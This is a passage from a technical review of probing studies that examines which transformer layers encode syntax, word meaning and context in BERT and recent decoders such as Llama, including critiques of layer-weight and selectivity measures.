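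Individual sentences did not always follow the order either. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes on the 12-block BERT-base at first labelled "today" as a common noun and a date. The part of speech changed to proper noun over layers 3 to 5 and the entity type changed to organisation in layers 4 and 5, which fits a reading of "china today" as the name of a broadcaster. "He smoked toronto in the playoffs" was a clearer exception. The label for the semantic role of "toronto" was stable by layer 2 or 3, but its entity type changed from a place to an organisation (the team) only over layers 3 to 7. BERT can evidently use higher-level information to revise a lower-level label, which a strict pipeline can't do.

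Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, stated the hierarchy more boldly, with surface features at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. They probed each layer of BERT-base alone on ten tasks, using the vector of the special token that starts every input. Their scores, in percent, were:

| Task | Group | Best layer | Best score | Score at layer 12 |
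|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence | surface | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 |
| Which word it contains | surface | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | syntactic | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | syntactic | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | syntactic | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Tense | semantic | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Singular or plural subject | semantic | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
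| Singular or plural object | semantic | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| Whether a noun or verb is out of place | semantic | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Whether two clauses are swapped | semantic | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |

Unlike the other tasks, the surface tasks peak in the early layers, and their scores then fall a long way. Jawahar and colleagues also probed an untrained BERT with random weights, and at layer 12 it predicted sentence length 21.4 points better than the trained model. They suggest that training replaces such simple information with more complex features.

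The choice of token affects the early part of these curves. The start token isn't a word, so its vector gets all its information about the sentence through attention. Accuracy at identifying which word the sentence contains rose from 24.9% at layer 1 to 65.0% at layer 2. This rise shows how quickly the start token collects information, but the words' own vectors could have held the words' identities all along.

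Jawahar and colleagues found better evidence for syntax in the middle layers when they tested subject-verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb must agree with "keys", not the closer noun "cabinet". They masked the verb and trained a probe to predict from its vector whether it should be singular or plural. When no distracting noun came between subject and verb, every layer scored above 90%. With four such nouns, the score rose from 20% at layer 1 to 48.9% at layer 9, then fell slightly. Guessing would score 50%, so the probe seems to have followed the distracting nouns when it used the early layers. It did so less by layer 9, but was still no better than chance.

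They also tried to reconstruct BERT's sentence vectors by combining each word's input embedding with a code for its position. A code for right-to-left position, which counts from the end of the sentence, worked at least as well as any other in layers 1 to 4. From layer 5 on, a code for the word's place in the syntax tree gave the smallest error. This result is a more direct sign of sentence structure than accuracy on tense or number, though the tree code's advantage was small.

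The order also appeared outside English. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) ran edge probes for parts of speech, dependencies, entities and coreference on BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, and on multilingual BERT, which covers 104 languages. The mixing weights peaked in layers 5 to 9 of 12 and declined towards the top. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the last layers lose generalisations because they reconstruct the input words. The multilingual model peaked earlier than the Dutch one on every task. For parts of speech and dependencies, the weight curves had nearly the same shape on Wikipedia text as on news articles.

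### Why a large weight need not mean more information

Tenney et al. and de Vries et al. treated a layer's mixing weight as an indication of how much the layer contributes to a task. Fayyaz et al. pointed out that the weight also has to compensate for the norm (length) of the layer's vectors.

Take a mix of two layers whose vectors have lengths 1 and 10. For both to contribute equally to the sum, the weights must satisfy

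$$s_0 \cdot 1 = s_1 \cdot 10, \qquad s_0 + s_1 = 1$$

which gives $s_0 = 10/11 \approx 0.91$ and $s_1 = 1/11 \approx 0.09$. Someone who read these weights as amounts of information would conclude that the layer with short vectors matters ten times as much, when the two contributions are the same size. The scaling factor $\gamma$ can't correct this, because it multiplies both layers together. Nor is a plain average a neutral choice: with weights of 0.5 each, the layer with long vectors contributes ten times as much as the other.

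Fayyaz and colleagues measured vector lengths on samples of 500 tokens. In BERT, the lengths were about the same at every layer. In XLNet, the vectors at layer 0 were far shorter than those at any other layer. Vectors that short have little effect on a probe's weighted sum unless their weight is large. This could explain the large weight on layer 0 that led Toshniwal and colleagues to conclude in 2020 that XLNet relies heavily on its input embeddings for coreference. When Fayyaz and colleagues tested XLNet's layers one at a time, layer 9 did best on coreference.

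They offer two remedies. One is to normalise every layer's vectors before mixing them, as Peters and colleagues had done for some of ELMo's tasks. The other is to probe each layer separately. Fayyaz and colleagues preferred this and did it with minimum description length.

Normalising makes the vectors equally long, but the part that matters for the task may still be a small share of one layer's vectors and a large share of another's. In layers where one or two huge dimensions dominate, the useful dimensions become tiny after normalisation, and the probe again needs a larger weight to use them. Probing layers separately avoids comparing their scales, but it can't show that two layers complement each other, which is the reason for mixing them.

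Even when the hidden states of all layers have equal lengths, the weights are not fully determined. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so weight can shift from layer 7 to layer 8 with little effect on the sum. A smooth rise and fall in weight across several layers is therefore better evidence than the exact layer where the weight peaks.

The objection weakens comparisons between models more than it weakens the original results on BERT, whose vector lengths vary little. For example, De Vries and colleagues found that probes put more weight on layer 0 in BERTje than in multilingual BERT, which they attributed to the ambiguity of word pieces that many languages share. But a difference in vector length at layer 0 could produce the same result, and the weights alone are not enough to rule this out. The objection applies less to cumulative scoring, which relies on the probes' scores,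 although each probe still uses a mix of layers.

### How firm was the order?

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the published results with statistical tests. For Jawahar and colleagues' ten tasks, they used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare each task's best layer with its place in the supposed order of surface, syntax and semantics. Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.596 for all ten tasks but only 0.269 without the two surface tasks, because the syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and four of the five semantic tasks peak at the same three layers (see the table above).

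Many of the peaks are also barely higher than the results at neighbouring layers. Accuracy on tense stayed between 89.5% and 90.0% from layer 5 to layer 12, so calling layer 9 the best is close to arbitrary. The semantic label is also questionable for some tasks, because tense and number are arguably matters of grammar. A reviewer of Niu and colleagues' paper made this point, and they agreed. If the three tasks that test tense and number move to the syntactic group, only two semantic tasks remain, which is too few to establish which layers carry semantic information.

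The results of Tenney and colleagues were harder to judge. Niu and colleagues found that the order of the pipeline correlated strongly with the expected layer ($r = 0.933$) but weakly with the centre of gravity ($r = 0.319$). The second correlation is weak in large part because the proto-role and relation tasks come last in the order, but their nearly even weights put their centres of gravity close to layer 12. Over the other six tasks, the correlation is about 0.87. The mixing weights therefore support the order for tasks that have a preferred layer, although six tasks is a small sample.

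The strong correlation for the expected layer has a different weakness. The formula multiplies each gain by its layer number, so a small late gain can count for more than a large early one. Suppose a probe on BERT-large gains 10 points at layer 1 and, perhaps by chance, 1 point at layer 20. Its expected layer is $(10 + 20)/11 \approx 2.7$, and two thirds of the numerator comes from the 1-point gain. Niu and colleagues compare the result to a torque, a turning force that grows with distance from the pivot.

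Some of the gains could realistically be due to chance, because scores also often fell when a probe was given one more layer. They should never fall, since the probe still has access to all the earlier information. Tenney and colleagues attributed the drops to overfitting, as did de Vries and colleagues, who saw similar drops in the later layers of their Dutch models.

For all eight tasks, the largest gain came within the first four layers of BERT-large, and for six of them it came at layer 1. The tasks differed mainly in how gains continued after that, levelling off quickly for parts of speech but continuing in small amounts over many layers for the semantic tasks. Niu and colleagues measured how concentrated the gains were, and this measure correlated with the order of the pipeline nearly as well as the expected layer did ($r = -0.869$). They argue that the data fit equally well with surface,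 syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

Their own probe, GridLoc, weights both tokens and layers, and computes new weights for each sentence. They trained it on Jawahar and colleagues' ten tasks with 20 random seeds, recording the weights after each of 30 rounds of training. Surface tasks again favoured lower layers ($\tau = 0.503$ for the ten tasks), and syntactic and semantic tasks were again almost indistinguishable by layer ($\tau = 0.134$). On the task of detecting swapped words, the favoured layer varied between sentences with a standard deviation of 2.16 layers under one seed and 0.78 under another, so a pattern found in a single run of such a probe could come from the random seed rather than from BERT.

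The choice of token was much steadier. The probe relied on the verb or its ending to find the tense, and on the object noun to find the number of the object, usually at every layer. For the depth of the syntax tree, however, it relied more on prepositions around layer 3 and nouns around layer 7. Prepositions and nouns belong to the same level of the classical pipeline, so a division of layers by linguistic level doesn't explain this pattern. GridLoc's layer weights may also reflect vector length, though this effect should be small in BERT.

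De Vries and colleagues had found comparable variation within part-of-speech tagging. They trained 26 probes, one for each of the 13 layers in their two models. All 26 tagged 85% of the test words correctly, so the layers differed only on the remaining 1,720 words. For words from closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, accuracy rose until about layer 6 and then held steady. Accuracy peaked in a later layer for verbs than for nouns, and it fell in the later layers for adjectives and adverbs.

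The probes on BERTje labelled some words correctly in one layer, wrongly in a later one, and then correctly again. For example, they mislabelled the adjective "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") as a proper noun in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 but labelled it correctly in the others. De Vries and colleagues therefore advise against taking features from the single best layer and recommend combining several or all of them. Their error analysis shows that the layers make different mistakes, so combining them could help, but it doesn't establish by how much.

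### What survives of the pipeline

The best-supported part of the pipeline picture is that a word's identity is easiest to extract from the lowest layers, while features that depend on the rest of the sentence become easier to extract higher up. Performance on tasks that need only local context, such as part-of-speech tagging, tends to level off at a lower layer than performance on coreference. The early studies did not show that syntax and semantics occupy separate layers, or that BERT finishes one before it starts the other.

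Newer models show a similar contrast. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, for a word's dictionary form and its inflection, which includes tense and number. Linear probes recovered the dictionary form with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, but accuracy declined in later layers, from 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-large. Accuracy fell less when the probes were small neural networks, so some of the information remained in a form that linear probes can't recover. Accuracy for inflection stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer. This supports Niu and colleagues' doubts about using tense and number to locate meaning, since every layer represents them about equally well.

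Meaning does look more concentrated when the test compares whole sentences. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter decoder. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired each original sentence with a paraphrase. For each type of pair, they measured how closely the nearest neighbours in the two sets of sentences matched, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

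Similarity between sentences with the same syntax stayed above 0.7 at every layer. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and dropped clearly only at the last layer. Acevedo and colleagues say this partially confirms the pipeline. In their results, meaning emerges later than syntax but does not replace it.

Their measure of syntax is shallow, however. A model can work out most of a sentence's parts of speech from the words alone, so high similarity in the early layers doesn't show that the model has parsed the sentence there. All the sentences had ten words or fewer, which leaves out the long-distance dependencies that had needed BERT's higher layers. The depth of the semantic phase also varies between models. It came earlier in Gemma 3 12B than in DeepSeek-V3, and in Gemma a dip followed it.

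Acevedo and colleagues then tested whether meaning and syntax can be separated in a sentence's vector. They estimated the direction that represents a sentence's meaning by averaging the vectors of its translations into six languages, and removed that direction from the sentence's vector. A probe's best accuracy at naming the sequence of parts of speech stayed at 0.85, but the rate at which the correct paraphrase was among the three closest sentences fell from 0.85 to 0.66. When they instead removed a direction for syntax, estimated from sentences with the same structure, the probe's accuracy fell to 0.10 and the paraphrase rate rose to 0.90. However, removing syntax made paraphrases less similar on the nearest-neighbour measure, so how separable meaning and syntax appear depends on the test.

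*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 open models and found that the syntactic features extracted by probing did not predict how well the models did on targeted tests of English grammar.

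## In which layers is word meaning easiest to recover?

In recent decoders, a word's meaning is usually easiest to recover from its own hidden state in the early or middle layers. In encoders such as BERT, the best layer tends to be a middle or upper one. Both patterns have exceptions, and the best layer within a single model can vary widely depending on the test.

### The target word and the end of the prompt in Llama 2

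The natural starting point for decoders is the Word-in-Context study of Llama 2 by Liu and colleagues. They tuned the similarity threshold for "same meaning" separately for each layer on 638 development pairs, and they standardised the vectors to correct for anisotropy. The best layers, with accuracy in percent on the test pairs, were:

| Input | Vector taken from | Best layer | Accuracy | Without standardising |
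|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, sentence once | target word | 11 of 32 | 63.6 | 60.9 (layer 6) |
| Llama 2, sentence repeated | target word in the second copy | 8 of 32 | 68.1 | 64.5 (layer 9) |
| Llama 2, prompt for the meaning | final colon | 21 of 32 | 72.7 | 71.1 (layer 28) |
| BERT-large, sentence once | target word | 22 of 24 | 71.0 | 67.8 (layer 23) |

In Llama 2, the target word's vector works best for recovering meaning a quarter to a third of the way up the layers. Accuracy then falls but is still above chance at the last layer. The vector at the colon keeps improving until about two thirds of the way up. BERT-large peaks close to its last layer.

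The exact layer numbers are less certain than they look in the table. With 1,400 test pairs, an accuracy of 68% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is enough to reorder neighbouring layers. Standardising the vectors also moved the best layer by five places for the single sentence and by seven for the prompt. But the colon's best layer is well above the target word's with or without standardisation.

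Liu and colleagues explain the difference by what the model has to predict at each position. At "bank" in "the bank of the river", it has to predict "of". The early layers use the available context to determine what "bank" means, while the later ones increasingly prepare to predict the next word, for which the sense of "bank" is only partly useful. If the prompt is a request for the meaning of "bank" in one word, ending with a colon, the word predicted at the colon should express that meaning, as "shore" might, so preparing the prediction makes the sense easier to recover.

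One test of this explanation used a vector from the word just before the target in the repeated sentence, such as the "the" in front of the second "bank". The sentence has already appeared once, so the model can predict that "bank" comes next. Accuracy at this position rose with depth, much as it did at the colon. Predicting the word "bank" isn't enough to solve the task, because both sentences in a pair contain the target word. The vector at "the" must therefore also carry information about how the sentence uses "bank".

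Liu and colleagues describe the curve for the prompt as rising throughout, but it peaked at layer 21, and the last eleven layers brought no further gain. Their explanation agrees with the experiment by Voita and colleagues, who changed only the training task and found that information about the current token decreased in the next-word model. The Word-in-Context results come from one decoder and one language.

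### Homonyms in 21 models

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested whether the pattern holds more widely. They used homonyms, which are words with two unrelated meanings, and had language models write ten sentences for each meaning. They then measured how much closer a word's vectors are when it has the same meaning than when it has different ones:

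$$D = (s_{\text{same}} - b_{\text{same}}) - (s_{\text{cross}} - b_{\text{cross}})$$

$s$ is 90° minus the angle between two vectors of the homonym, averaged over pairs of sentences. $b$, which corrects for anisotropy, is the same average for randomly chosen words. Suppose two uses of "bank" for money are 50° apart on average, while a money use and a river use are 65° apart. If the two baselines are equal, they cancel and $D$ is 15.

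The best layers for six of the 21 models show how little they have in common:

| Model | Type | Best layer, English | Relative depth, English | $D$, English | Relative depth, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | encoder | 15 of 24 | 63% | 20.8 | not tested |
| RoBERTa-large | encoder | 21 of 24 | 88% | 13.0 | 63% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | encoder | 12 of 24 | 50% | 25.3 | 63% |
| GPT-2 XL | decoder | 48 of 48 | 100% | 15.8 | 60% |
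| Llama 3.1 8B | decoder | 6 of 32 | 19% | 16.9 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | decoder | 8 of 28 | 29% | 14.0 | 36% |

The newer decoders peak early in English, as Llama 2 did. The training task can't fully explain this, because GPT-2 XL was also trained to predict the next word but separates the meanings best at its last layer. The large shift in Llama 3.1's peak between English and Chinese deserves some caution, because its Chinese score reached only 6.7 and the Llama models' curves were nearly flat over the upper layers, where small differences decide which layer scores highest.

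BERT-large's best layer is 15 here and 22 in the Word-in-Context study, but the two studies use different measures. $D$ measures the average gap between same-sense and different-sense pairs, so it can be large even if the similarities vary so much that many pairs fall on the wrong side of any threshold. The Word-in-Context study measures accuracy, which depends on how many pairs fall on the wrong side. The tests also differ in that Word-in-Context isn't limited to unrelated meanings.

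Some of the separation in early layers may be grammatical. Half of the homonyms had meanings that belong to different parts of speech, such as "fly" the insect and "fly" the verb. Ma and colleagues found that models separated these more strongly than homonyms whose meanings share a part of speech. In English, this advantage was almost always clearest at an earlier layer than the one with the highest overall score. A layer chosen using a mixed list of homonyms could therefore be too early to distinguish two noun meanings of the same word.

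Word senses can also be well separated in more than one part of a model. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports a score based on cosine similarity, on which lower values mean better-separated senses. Among the layers listed for Llama 2 13B, the score was 0.262 at layer 10, a quarter of the way up the model, 0.476 at layer 20 and 0.261 at the last layer. Reporting only the best layer would leave out layer 10, which did almost as well.

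Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, found that word senses were furthest apart in the middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B, measured by the cosine distance between a word's vectors in two sentences that use it in different senses. The distance shrank in later layers. This conflicts with Ma and colleagues' result for Llama 3.2 3B. Their best layer for English was layer 6 of 28, which Scott and colleagues count as early.

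The likely reason is that a word's vector also moves when its sense stays the same, and a raw distance includes that movement. Scott and colleagues ran a control on Llama that allows a rough correction. They compared the vectors of the same word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". Their median distances were:

| Layers of Llama 3.2 3B | Different senses | Reordered sentences | Difference |
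|---|---|---|---|
| Early (0–6) | 0.483 | 0.113 | 0.370 |
| Middle (7–16) | 0.546 | 0.223 | 0.323 |
| Late (17–27) | 0.482 | 0.190 | 0.292 |

After the subtraction, the early layers rank first, as they do in Ma and colleagues' results. The subtraction is only a rough correction because reordered sentences share all their words. Two unrelated sentences that use "bank" in the same sense would be a better control, and their distances would probably be larger.

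The word's two vectors moved closer together in the late layers, but the model's predictions for the next word grew further apart. Scott and colleagues then swapped the word's vector between the two sentences and let the model continue. After swaps in the late layers, about 95% of the ten most likely next words matched those of the sentence that had supplied the vector. This result is almost guaranteed near the final layer, because the model computes its prediction from the vector that was swapped. It does show that two vectors can be fairly similar by cosine and still lead to very different predictions. Those predictions may differ because of grammar as well as the word's sense.

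*Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (Trott and Rivière, 2026) compared encoders with human ratings of how related a word's uses are in pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". These ratings are a finer measure than a choice between two meanings. In 24 BERT-family models covering English and Spanish, the cosine distance between the word's two vectors predicted the ratings better in later layers. The analysis fitted a straight-line trend across depth, so it can't show whether the best layer was the last one or somewhat below it.

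### Properties of words in ten models

These tests all concern word sense, but Tikhomirova and Wulff studied general word meaning in the fullest recent comparison of layers. Most of the 58 word features they used come from people's ratings of words or reaction times to them. These include concreteness, the age at which people learn a word, and valence (how positive or negative it seems). A few features, such as frequency, come from counting words in text. They tested five encoders, including BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, and five decoders, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B.

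They obtained a vector for each word in three ways:

- *Isolated:* the model receives the word alone.
- *Template:* the word appears in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?"
- *Averaged:* the model reads 50 sentences containing the word, and the researchers average its vectors.

Each combination of feature, model, layer and method had its own ridge probe, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The probe learned from part of a random set of 4,000 words and predicted the feature for the rest. Repeating this with different splits and word sets gave 50 scores, which were averaged.

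Context helped with every feature, raising the median selectivity by 0.112 compared with isolated words, and averaging over 50 sentences worked better than the template. Selectivity peaked more sharply and in later layers for isolated words, while words in context kept 80% to 90% of the peak selectivity through large parts of the network. Word meaning is therefore almost as accessible in many layers as at the peak when the word appears in a sentence. A researcher who tests only single words could wrongly conclude that it is concentrated in a few fairly late layers.

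The features followed a similar order in all ten models. Frequency and other measures of usage came early, and valence, concreteness and social meaning came later. Tikhomirova and Wulff located each feature by its centre of gravity and correlated the resulting orders between models. With averaged vectors, every correlation was above 0.30, and some within the encoders or within the decoders were above 0.70. A correlation of 0.30 is weak, so one model's order predicts another's much better when both models are of the same type. The orders remained similar without the features counted from text.

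Studies of emotion suggest that the order won't hold for every model. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 E4B encodes valence in its early layers, while Apertus 8B builds it up through its late layers. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) used each layer's vectors to place emotions on a two-dimensional map, then compared the maps with human ratings of valence and arousal (emotional intensity). The match was statistically significant in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, but in only 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral 7B, including the last 14. A significant match indicates that a layer contains some of this structure, but doesn't establish which layer represents it best.

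### Are the last layers really worse?

Tikhomirova and Wulff found that, by selectivity, the top layer was not the best for any feature in any of their ten models. The choice of score made little difference in the decoders, where the last fifth of the layers held only 0.86% of the best layers by selectivity and 0.52% by raw $R^2$. It reversed the conclusion in the encoders, where the last fifth held 29.66% of the best layers by raw $R^2$, more than its proportional share, but only 7.41% by selectivity.

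The ranking reverses because selectivity subtracts the control's scores on shuffled values, which are negative. Suppose an upper layer of an encoder has a real $R^2$ of 0.60 and a control score of −0.05, while a middle layer has 0.58 and −0.10. The upper layer has the higher raw $R^2$, but the middle layer has the higher selectivity, 0.68 to 0.65, because its probe did worse on the shuffled values.

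A layer can do worse on the control for reasons that have little to do with meaning. One possible reason is that its vectors are longer. A probe needs only small weights when the vectors are long, so the ridge penalty, which applies to the weights, restrains it less and it can overfit more. Differences in vector length between layers could therefore affect selectivity.

Raw $R^2$ is the more relevant score for predicting the concreteness or valence of new words, because it already measures performance on words the probe hasn't seen. Raw $R^2$ gives no reason to rule out an encoder's upper layers.

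### "Concept depth"

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, tested a related claim, that models handle simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. They trained a linear probe at each layer of older Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on nine yes-or-no tasks. These included judging whether a statement about a city is true, whether a film review is positive and whether a headline is sarcastic. The probes classified whole prompts, so the results concern text meaning and reasoning more than the meaning of individual words.

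Accuracy on the city statements rose quickly to nearly perfect. On StrategyQA, whose questions require several unstated steps of reasoning, accuracy peaked in the middle layers and did not reliably pass 70%. Jin and colleagues concluded that complex tasks need deeper layers, but this largely follows from how they defined complexity. They called a task easy if the probes did well at an early or middle layer, and complex if the probes succeeded only later or not at all.

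The type of task is a poor guide to its difficulty. The city statements were classed as easy and those in Counterfact, another set of factual statements, as complex, although both sets include claims about where places are. How well a model has learned the particular facts may matter more than how abstract they are.

Two other results don't depend on the labels. Within a model family, larger models generally reached their plateau at a smaller relative depth, though on a coin-flipping task the larger Qwen models reached it later. In Gemma 2B, adding random text before the question moved the plateau to deeper layers, so the plateau's depth for a given task can vary even within one model.

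### Where the evidence agrees

López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models*, reviewed 160 papers from 2018 to October 2024 and called the location of semantic information "highly disputed". Most of the work they cite on BERT-type models favours the middle or higher layers, but some favours the lower layers and some finds the information spread through the whole model. The one point of consensus was that the lower layers are mostly lexical, meaning they stay close to the word itself.

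Researchers disagree partly because they use "meaning" for different things. The review cites Chronis and Erk, who found that, of BERT's twelve layers, layer 7 was best for judging how similar two words are and layer 12 was best for judging how related they are. "Cup" and "mug" are similar, whereas "cup" and "coffee" are only related.

The newer studies agree more closely on decoders. In recent decoders, a word's meaning usually becomes harder to recover from its own vector towards the top layers. Liu and colleagues found this with corrected cosine similarity, and Tikhomirova and Wulff found it with trained probes in five other models. Anisotropy affects probes less than it affects cosine similarity, so it is unlikely to be the whole cause. The larger GPT-2 models are exceptions in English, and the finding doesn't apply to the last token of a prompt that asks for the meaning.

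The best layer varies more among encoders than among decoders, but the choice of layer matters less. In the encoders Tikhomirova and Wulff tested, raw $R^2$ was on average 0.027 lower in the last fifth of the layers than in the best layer, compared with 0.051 lower in the decoders.

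## At what depth does a token take in its context?

Tokens generally take in nearby context at lower layers than distant context. In recent decoders, the pieces of a split word combine within the first few blocks, while a fact from earlier in the prompt may not reach the token where it is used until the middle of the model or later. Some of the evidence is causal and comes from experiments that changed hidden states or blocked attention, then measured the effect on later layers or the output. The rest is correlational and comes from probes and similarity scores.

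### Joining the pieces of a word

In a decoder, only the last token of a multi-token word can attend to all the others, so the model has to assemble the word there. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced this process in Llama 2 7B. They took 8,933 English words that have their own token, split them into pieces (for example, "poor" into "po" and "or"), and compared the vector at the last piece with the vector of the intact word. Their score, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between these two vectors just before the final block. The model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction for the intact word in 78% of the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and in 24% of the lowest fifth.

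Busigin and Pinter then paired splits that worked with splits that failed. The splits of "poor" and "error" both end in "or", so any difference at that piece has to come from the piece before it. They copied the output of one component from the run on "poor" into the run on "error", and measured how far this moved the final vector towards "poor". Copying the attention output of the second block closed 53% of the gap, more than copying any other component's output. Doing the same with ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" had about an eighth of the effect.

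In another set of pairs, the two words shared their first piece, as "folder" and "food" share "fo". The attention output closed only 1% of the gap for these pairs, while the feed-forward output of the same block closed 53%. This is causal evidence that attention brings in information about the first piece and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece.

*From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes the model as retrieving whole-word representations from its feed-forward layers, which act as a kind of memory. Busigin and Pinter reject the idea of a discrete lookup because canonicity rose smoothly as they scaled the feed-forward output from zero to full strength. But their test doesn't rule out a lookup, since gradually scaling a vector retrieved that way could also produce a smooth rise.

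Longer words needed more depth. Closing 80% of the gap took three blocks for words split into two pieces and seven for words split into six. All twelve models tested showed the same division of labour, but the depth depended on how they encode word order. Models with rotary position encoding, in which attention depends on the distance between tokens, needed 1 to 5 layers, while those with a learned vector for each absolute position needed 5 to 10. A vector from the first few layers may therefore represent a word fragment instead of the word. It is unconfirmed whether rare words and names behave the same way, because they have no single-token version to compare with.

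### From single words to analogies

Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, tested how depth changes with the number of words that a property involves. He ran very short texts through Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, and trained linear classifiers and regressions on each layer:

- For single items, the text was a phrase such as "An apple", and the classifier predicted properties such as whether the object is edible. Accuracy peaked in layers 2 to 7.
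- For pairs, such as a church and an organ, the probe predicted whether the two are related. Results peaked in layers 8 to 12.
- For analogies, the classifier distinguished "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" from the version that ends "a chicken and an egg". Accuracy peaked in layers 10 to 15.

The difference in depth between items and pairs is clear, but that between pairs and analogies is much less certain because the two ranges overlap and the analogy test used only fifty analogies and their variants. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so the number of words may not be the only reason for the order.

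Bogdan then added about 100 words of filler after each text and trained the classifiers on the last word of the filler. The best layers moved deeper, although the properties were the same. Filler placed before the text had almost no effect. The depth of the best layer therefore also depends on how far information has to travel, and a deep best layer doesn't show that a property is abstract.

In the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B, pairs and analogies peaked twice, at layers 12 to 16 and 25 to 33. The second peak is at a relative depth of 31% to 41%, close to the small model's peak for pairs (29% to 43%), so the earlier peak is the one the small model lacked. The dip between the peaks was clearest in the attention and feed-forward outputs at each layer, and the hidden states may have lost less information. A later write-up of the experiments, *I have been poking around with LLMs*, reports that the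 results replicated in Qwen 2.5 72B but not in DeepSeek V2.5. All these findings are correlational.

### Merging the tokens of a phrase

If a model has already combined several tokens into a unit, replacing their vectors with one merged vector should do little harm. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, tested this with a method called constituent-aware pooling. At a chosen layer, they merged the pieces of each word, or all the words of a phrase identified by a parser, and let the model continue with the shorter sequence. In one task, the model had to name a word from its definition. They used only examples that the model had answered correctly before the change. Averaging the pieces of each word lowered accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

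| Model | At 1% of depth | At 25% | At 75% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
| Qwen 3B | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

The damage shrank with depth in every model except Gemma. Merging whole phrases caused sharp drops when the task was to give a synonym or a more general term. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models combine meanings gradually over many layers instead of in one place.

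The experiment is causal, but its results have more than one explanation. A small loss in the top layers doesn't show that phrases have become units, because the token that produces the answer may no longer depend on the others at that depth. A large loss in lower layers may come from giving the next layer an unfamiliar kind of input.

One control does show that word boundaries matter. In a fine-tuned Llama 3 3B, merging the tokens of each word a quarter of the way up the layers left accuracy at 68.9%, while merging random groups of tokens left it at 39.0%. But accuracy fell to 3.0% when the researchers repeated each merged vector to keep the sequence at its original length. Repetition removes no further information, so the form of the input alone can ruin performance. The accuracy lost by merging words therefore can't reliably measure how much combining remains to be done at that depth.

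The method of merging mattered too. At a quarter of the model's depth, keeping only the last piece of each word lowered Llama 3 8B's score by 94.6 points, compared with 5.9 for averaging the pieces. This looks inconsistent with Busigin and Pinter's finding that the last piece comes to represent the whole word. Part of the loss may arise because other tokens still attend to the earlier pieces, but this is unlikely to explain all of it, since most common English words are single tokens in Llama 3.

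### The same word in different sentences

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much the rest of a sentence changes a word's vector. For a word $w$ that occurs in $n$ sentences, self-similarity at layer $\ell$ is the average cosine similarity between its vectors:

$$S_\ell(w) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j<k}\cos(h_{\ell,j},\,h_{\ell,k})$$

Ethayarajh corrected for anisotropy by subtracting the average similarity of randomly chosen words at the same layer. If the vectors for "dog" have an average similarity of 0.95 but random words average 0.99, the corrected score is −0.04, which means the occurrences of "dog" are less alike than random words.

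The corrected score fell with depth in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, and was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer. The words whose vectors varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which don't have many distinct senses, so much of the variation must reflect something other than word sense. In a decoder, the next word is one likely source, since the top layers at "the" are used to predict a different noun in each sentence.

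The vectors of words in the same sentence grew more alike with depth in ELMo but generally less alike in BERT. In most layers of GPT-2, they were about as similar as those of random words.

These results are correlational, and subtracting an average doesn't remove the distortion from a few large dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel later found.

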